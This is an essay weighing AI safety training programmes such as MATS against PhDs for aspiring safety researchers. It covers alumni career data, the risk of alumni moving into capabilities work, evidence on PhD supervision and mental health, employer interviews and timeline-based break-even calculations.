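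AI Safety Camp, a part-time online program, runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* found that, of the programs it reviewed, only this one had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Arb Research, a consultancy, carried out the assessment, which examined the program's costs.

Arb compared the cost of producing a good new researcher, about $40,000, with the cost of funding an independent one, about $80,000 a year. MATS called this a false equivalence, because there would be nobody to fund if nobody had trained them. It argued that the main shortage was mentoring, not money. It also thought Arb should have counted the benefit to mentors, some of whom learn to lead research by supervising fellows. Arb replied that it had left out effects it couldn't model well, to keep the estimate conservative, and agreed that the benefit to mentors deserved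 a follow-up.

Arb also accepted that the two programs' costs per researcher aren't directly comparable, because many people do the camp first and MATS later. Clay found nine people who had gone directly between the two. Both programs can count the same person as a success, so adding up their results would count some researchers twice.

### AI companies and capabilities work

A training program could also do harm by supplying people who make AI more powerful. A commenter in the November 2025 thread described helping MIRI recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020. By their own account, their clearest effect on any participant was on one person who had seemed uninterested in AI safety. That person quit a job outside machine learning and went to work on capabilities at OpenAI.

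Kidd first wrote that 27% of alumni worked at frontier labs, and the same commenter told him that this figure would alarm them in his position. Kidd then corrected his claim: 27% is the share of alumni in AI safety who work at for-profit companies of any kind, or 22% of all alumni. These companies include safety startups, so fewer than 22% may be doing safety work at the frontier developers.

People disagree about whether even those jobs are good for safety. Habryka argued in the thread that safety researchers at frontier companies come under pressure to understate the risks. Another commenter asked why scarce charitable money should help extremely rich companies recruit. A milder remark, quoted in a discussion of *Survey of AI safety*, was that most fellowships act as internship programs for the labs, "which is fine", but that the field should do more to attract experienced people. Defenders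 of the jobs reply that some alignment research needs direct access to frontier models, and that whoever builds very powerful AI should have a strong safety team. The complaint about money seems the hardest to answer, since the companies could pay for this training themselves.

Far fewer alumni work on capabilities. In the 2024 survey, one respondent (1.4%) did. Two more alumni with such jobs replied too late for the statistics, and including them would give 3 of 74, or 4.1%. According to MATS, one of the three was on Anthropic's pretraining team, another did both alignment and pretraining there, and the third worked on safety-related startups at an incubator. The labels are therefore rough, since a job counted as capabilities work can include safety work, and vice versa.

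In 2023, MATS made two main arguments in its defense. It said most fellows would have gone into AI or machine learning anyway, since the typical fellow was already a graduate student in a technical subject. It also estimated that one additional typical fellow working on safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers did unimportant work and safety had more easy problems left. A MATS staff member later guessed the number was closer to 100, but said 10 would not be unreasonable.

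The argument is weakest where it relies on the "typical" machine-learning researcher. Such a researcher may add little to the risk, but the two people doing pretraining at Anthropic were helping to build some of the most capable models in the world. Critics of MATS think one such hire could undo the work of many safety researchers.

Whether a program does net harm depends on how many alumni work in safety for each one in capabilities, and on how much safety work a capabilities hire undoes. If the ratio is eight to one, the program does net harm once a capabilities hire undoes the work of more than eight safety hires. The available estimates of this ratio give very different break-even points.

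| Estimate | In safety | In capabilities | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 survey, jobs and internships only | 49% | 1.4% | 35 |
| Kidd, November 2025 | 80% | about 2%, frontier labs only | 40 |
| Clay, nine programs | about 80% | 4.5%, frontier labs outside safety teams | 18 |
| MATS's long-term career data | not given | not given | 8 |

MATS's ratio of eight to one is the least favorable, perhaps because it also counts capabilities jobs outside the frontier labs. MATS's 2023 estimate implies that a capabilities hire cancels a tenth to a fifth of the benefit of a safety hire. Even at that ratio, the program would do net harm only if the damage from each capabilities hire were at least 40 times greater than estimated.

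That is a large gap, but the table includes people MATS didn't influence. Suppose 80 alumni work in safety and 10 in capabilities, and that MATS caused 20 of the safety careers and 5 of the capabilities ones. The break-even point then falls from eight safety careers per capabilities career to four. If all 10 capabilities researchers would have taken such jobs anyway, MATS did no harm through them, whatever the exchange rate.

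Founders could change the balance more than employees could, because one company can hire many people. Kidd knew of two startups with roots in AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, that sell training environments for AI models, and about 150 organizations that promote safety. Habryka expected many more startups like those two, because selling such environments had only recently become very profitable, and he offered to bet on it.

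## Choosing between a program, a PhD and both

Nobody appears to have compared MATS fellows with similar people who did a PhD instead. Anyone choosing between the two therefore has to rely on arguments about what each route teaches and on studies of PhD students in general.

### The argument for a PhD

Adam Gleave, who did his PhD at Berkeley and runs the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, thinks many junior people in AI safety undervalue the degree. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, 2024) gives his reasons, which concern the job of research lead. A research lead generates and filters research ideas, decides what to do with the results and can supervise others. Gleave considers the shortage of research leads one of the field's main bottlenecks.

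He estimates that it takes about five years to become one, mostly through practice with frequent feedback. Testing an idea can easily take six months, while an experienced mentor can often tell at once whether it is promising. A student who brings a new idea every week could get about 25 judgements in the time it takes to test a single idea. Students also hear from other professors, postdocs and older students, and eventually start to disagree with their supervisor. A PhD puts these people in one place and pays for three to five years, which is enough time to try at least two risky agendas.

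Independent researchers choose their own ideas but rarely get regular feedback, and Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of it every other week. Engineers in companies and nonprofits get plenty of feedback, but mostly on how they carry out someone else's research agenda.

A short program offers mentoring for a limited time. One commenter took the popularity of MATS among mentors as a sign that many experienced researchers would happily give a junior person 30 minutes a week. Another replied that MATS mentoring ends too soon to develop good research taste. Even with the longest extension, a MATS fellow gets about 15 months. Nobody in the discussion had figures on how many mentors keep meeting their fellows afterwards.

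Gleave and colleagues don't recommend a PhD for most people in AI safety. Someone who wants to be very good at running experiments will learn faster as a research engineer on a strong team, and the degree is of limited use in communications, project management or operations. They also think an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than a PhD in a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety.

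### How well the argument holds up

PhD students can get weekly feedback only if their supervisors make time for it. In a survey by Nature Portfolio (2025), the publisher of the journal *Nature*, 48% of US PhD students across all subjects reported spending less than an hour a week with their supervisor. The minimum at MATS is an hour a week. However, 71% of the US students were satisfied with the guidance on their research, so some of them may not have wanted more time.

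The best causal evidence that good professors matter comes from a natural experiment in Nazi Germany, where mathematics departments lost professors because the regime expelled them, not because the students were weak. In *Quality matters*, Waldinger (2010) found that an increase of one standard deviation in faculty quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points.

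*Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2025) found a smaller effect of advisors in modern economics. It linked about 8,000 graduates of eight elite American universities to their advisors. Students of prolific advisors published more, but when a university employed more such advisors, its students' results improved much less than this difference would predict. Successful advisors seem to attract students who would have done well anyway. The two results are compatible, since losing a department's best mathematicians is a much bigger change than moving between professors at Harvard and Princeton. An applicant should probably worry more about avoiding a poor supervisor than about getting the most famous one.

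Supervisors also help students find jobs. *Networks in the market for researchers* (Hafner and Hedtrich, 2024) found that graduates were more than twice as likely to get a job at a given university if their advisor had a co-author there.

One commenter thought Gleave had missed the most important objection, that many PhDs teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes reward fraud. The commenter thought almost any job would be better preparation than working under an advisor who doesn't do clear and honest research. Gleave agreed that applicants should avoid such labs entirely, but disagreed about the jobs, because even an ordinary PhD drills students in comparing a method with a simple baseline, repeating runs with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. He often finds these missing from AI safety research by people who have neither a PhD nor a close mentor. A good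 MATS mentor could teach those habits within weeks, though, so this is mainly an argument against working alone.

**Companies.** Several commenters say OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without PhDs. One joined OpenAI without even an undergraduate degree, after publishing papers independently, and now explores their own research directions with advice from a manager, but warned that their case was unusual. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who quit a German PhD in technical AI safety, points out that the leads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. Gleave's impression is that most research leads at the companies do have PhDs, though that may partly reflect past hiring.

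Medicine offers some evidence that intensive research training can work outside a PhD. The NBER paper *Early Experience with Intensive Research Has Long-Lasting Effects* (2019) describes a program for young doctors at the US National Institutes of Health. Participants went into research, published and won grants more often than similar doctors who didn't take part. But they typically stayed for two or three years, far longer than MATS fellows do.

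**Mental health.** Satinsky and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation*, pooled 16 studies and estimated that 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression. The figure doesn't show how many would have had these symptoms in another job.

Swedish medical records allow a better comparison. *PhD studies hurt mental health, but less than previously feared* (Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues, 2024) found that 6.7% of PhD students received a diagnosis or medication for depression in a given year, compared with 5.6% of master's graduates who hadn't started a PhD. The two groups followed similar trends beforehand. The gap opened only after the PhD began, and was 2.4 percentage points by the fifth year. *The impact of PhD studies on mental health* (Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues, 2025) found that students'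 use of psychiatric medication had risen 40% by the fifth year, then fell once most had graduated.

A PhD seems to harm some people, but far fewer than the surveys might suggest. Swedish PhD students are university employees with strong labor rights, so Americans may fare worse. The University of Gothenburg's *Sharp increase in psychiatric medication among PhD students* lists older students, women and people with past mental health problems as at higher risk. There is no comparable study of MATS fellows. Gleave suspects that independent researchers and staff at some alignment nonprofits may do as badly as PhD students.

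**Relevance to safety.** Gleave says a PhD teaches students to predict whether a project will work, but concedes that it does little to teach them whether the project matters for safety. To make up for this, he suggests safety conferences, time at a safety research hub and internships. A commenter with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience was harsher, and guessed that students spend less than 1% of their time practicing how to develop and evaluate research programs. On that view, a PhD on an unrelated topic is mostly wasted time.

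Even a PhD student with a safety topic may lack computing power and access to the newest models. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* says its writer, a former student, often dropped ideas for lack of computing power. It still calls the problem only "a medium-sized deal", because people can do interpretability research and build benchmarks with smaller models.

**Finishing.** Of the engineering and computer science PhD students who started at the University of California between 2009 and 2014, 67% finished within eight years, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). Some of the rest presumably left for good jobs. People who received a computer science PhD in the United States in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from starting the doctoral program, according to the NCSES table *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, so Gleave's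 five years is a little short for an American student.

Overall, the replies leave Gleave's argument standing for a good PhD on a relevant topic, and weaken it badly for an average one.

### What employers told MATS

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. Organizations had many talented junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them, so they mostly hired people who needed little supervision. They relied most on having worked with a candidate, or on a strong reference from a researcher they trusted. Ordinary academic references carried little weight because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

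This favors a program whose mentors the employers know. A PhD supervisor who is well known in AI safety could presumably write an equally useful reference. But employers also said that three months is often too short to tell whether a fellow is independent or just works well under close supervision. Some wanted longer trials, while others suggested four-week ones to test more people.

MATS has an interest in these findings, since it supplies fellows and references to such employers and ended its account of the interviews by asking for donations. It also chose which organizations to interview, and it calls the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. The remark about three months is less flattering to MATS, though it also supports the case for the program's longer extension. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review from outside MATS, also concludes that senior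 researchers are scarce, but it relies partly on the same interviews. It estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026 alone, so having done one will probably do less to set a candidate apart than it used to.

In the interviews, most technical organizations still wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. But employers expected automation to reduce their need for junior people in this work within two to five years, and to increase their need for people who could choose directions and check what AI systems produce. They said senior engineers already got more out of AI tools because they noticed bad code that juniors often accepted.

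The change may come at the early end of that range. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. The share was below 1% in February.

This strengthens the case for learning research taste, through a program or a PhD, over learning to carry out experiments quickly, but it doesn't clearly strengthen the case for a five-year PhD. If AI agents can test in a week an idea that used to take six months, a junior researcher can learn from many more results per year and may need less time to develop good judgement. AI systems may also become good at choosing research questions before a student who starts a PhD in 2027 finishes.

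### How much better the later work must be

Gleave wrote that someone who expects transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution) in ten years could train for five years and still have five to contribute. A commenter objected that AI arriving "within ten years" might arrive next year, so early research is more likely to be done in time. Another replied that a PhD could be worthwhile if it made someone's research three times as good, even if it halved the time they had to do it.

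In a simple numerical example of this exchange, one person starts useful safety research a year from now, after a short program, and another starts five years from now, after a PhD. The example counts only research done in the next ten years and initially assumes that the PhD student produces nothing of value during the PhD. The chance that new safety research still matters halves every *H* years, so work done *t* years from now has a weight of 2^(−*t*/*H*). Adding up the weights from the starting year *s* to year 10 gives a total proportional to 2^(−*s*/*H*) − 2^(−10/*H*).

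With *H* at ten years, the early starter's total is 0.933 − 0.500 = 0.433 and the PhD graduate's is 0.707 − 0.500 = 0.207, so the graduate's work must be about 2.1 times as good to break even. The last column of the table instead assumes that, from year 1 to year 5, the PhD student does safety research half as valuable as the early starter's.

| Chance that research still matters | Needed if PhD research is worth nothing | Needed if PhD research is worth half |
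|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 1.8 times as good | 1.4 times |
| Halves every ten years | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Halves every three years | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |

If the student's research is as valuable as the other person's from the start, any later improvement makes the PhD worthwhile. The student's choice of topic can therefore matter as much as beliefs about AI timelines.

A student who starts in autumn 2027 and takes the American median of 5.7 years will finish nearly six and a half years from now. If the student produces nothing of value before then, the bar rises to 3.1 times if the chance halves every ten years, and 5.5 times if it halves every three. A large multiple is also harder to reach because the comparison is with someone who keeps learning on the job. But counting only ten years ignores most of the PhD graduate's career, which matters a lot if AI develops slowly.

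Current forecasts span the whole table. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert said 2050. If safety research stopped mattering then, the chance would halve in about 24 years and the bar would be 1.9. But in November 2026, Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Reading "high risk" as even odds gives the bottom row. These forecasts concern different events, and nobody knows exactly when safety research would stop being useful, so it seems unwise to choose a route that makes sense under only one forecast.

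### A procedure

The choice depends first on the job a person wants. Professors need a PhD, and a government agency may give one more weight than a short program. Research engineers and operations managers usually don't need one. For someone who wants to be a research lead, the choice depends on the offers they have.

Applicants are better off comparing actual offers, because the best option on one route is usually much better than a typical option on the other. Gleave and colleagues suggest asking how good the supervisor is as a researcher and as a mentor, how interested they are in AI safety, and how freely students can choose projects. Current students can answer most of these questions, and former students may be franker. It also matters whether a grant already fixes the topic, because that removes much of the freedom that makes a PhD attractive. The same questions apply to a MATS stream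 or a CHAI mentor. Pavliuk and Zhuchkova (2025) also conclude in *Choosing to succeed* that helping students make an informed choice of supervisor can reduce the risk of poor supervision.

A short program is a low-commitment way to test whether research suits someone, and is best done before starting a PhD. Fellows should propose some of the experiments themselves, or they will learn little about whether they can lead research. At the end, they can ask the mentor for a reference that covers research taste, speed, communication and independence, which employers told MATS they wanted to hear about.

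It's better to apply to PhDs before the program ends. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written for people starting in autumn 2025, says many deadlines fall on 15 December and some earlier, for PhDs that start the following September. Someone who misses this December's deadlines will usually have to wait until autumn 2028 to start. Applying takes between a few days and a few weeks of work, plus a fee of around $80 per program. Letters of recommendation take the longest, so it's best to request them first. Applicants can decline an offer, but the post advises telling the prospective supervisor about any doubts, and never doing a PhD without funding.

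One PhD application is rarely enough. The Computing Research Association (CRA) counted 47,267 applications and 5,955 offers for computing PhDs in 2025, about one offer for every eight applications, though slightly different sets of departments reported the two numbers.

Finally, it helps to write down in advance what would change the plan. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* describes how its author promised, before starting the PhD, to reconsider later. When the time came, the author was unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed in the work's impact, and the promise made it easier to leave. Without one, students may stay because quitting feels like failure.

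### Two examples

For example, an engineer with five years in software and no research experience thinks she might like to lead research. A PhD application this month would probably be weak, because nobody could write her a reference about her research. When applications for the summer 2027 MATS program open on 17 December, she applies to it and to engineering jobs at safety organizations.

If she gets into MATS, she decides beforehand to apply to PhDs in December 2027 only if she enjoys choosing experiments as well as running them and her mentor rates her ideas as highly as her code. Otherwise she looks for a research engineering job. Even if both conditions are met, a job with a strong mentor and some freedom to pursue her own ideas would probably be better, because a PhD starting in autumn 2028 might last until 2034. If MATS narrowly rejects her, she shouldn't conclude much from it, and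 can try another program or a small project with a researcher who will give feedback.

The second person is a graduate with research experience who wants to become a research lead and has a funded PhD offer for autumn 2027. Former students confirm that the supervisor, who works on AI safety, meets students every week and lets them choose their projects. The graduate should probably accept, since he can do relevant research from the first year and few jobs would give him as much freedom. If the dates fit, he could still do MATS the summer before to meet potential employers and get a second opinion on his ideas, but he would need to apply before most PhD offers arrive.

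If MATS offers him an extension, he can ask the university to defer his place, but he shouldn't give it up for 6 to 12 months of funding. A permanent job with an equally good mentor and similar freedom would make the choice harder, especially if he expects very powerful AI within a few years. He sets a date, perhaps the end of his second year, to check whether he is working on his own ideas and whether safety researchers outside his lab find them useful. If neither is true, he changes supervisor or leaves.

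An applicant should turn down a PhD offer if the supervisor has no interest in safety, a grant has already fixed the topic, and MATS or a good safety job is available.
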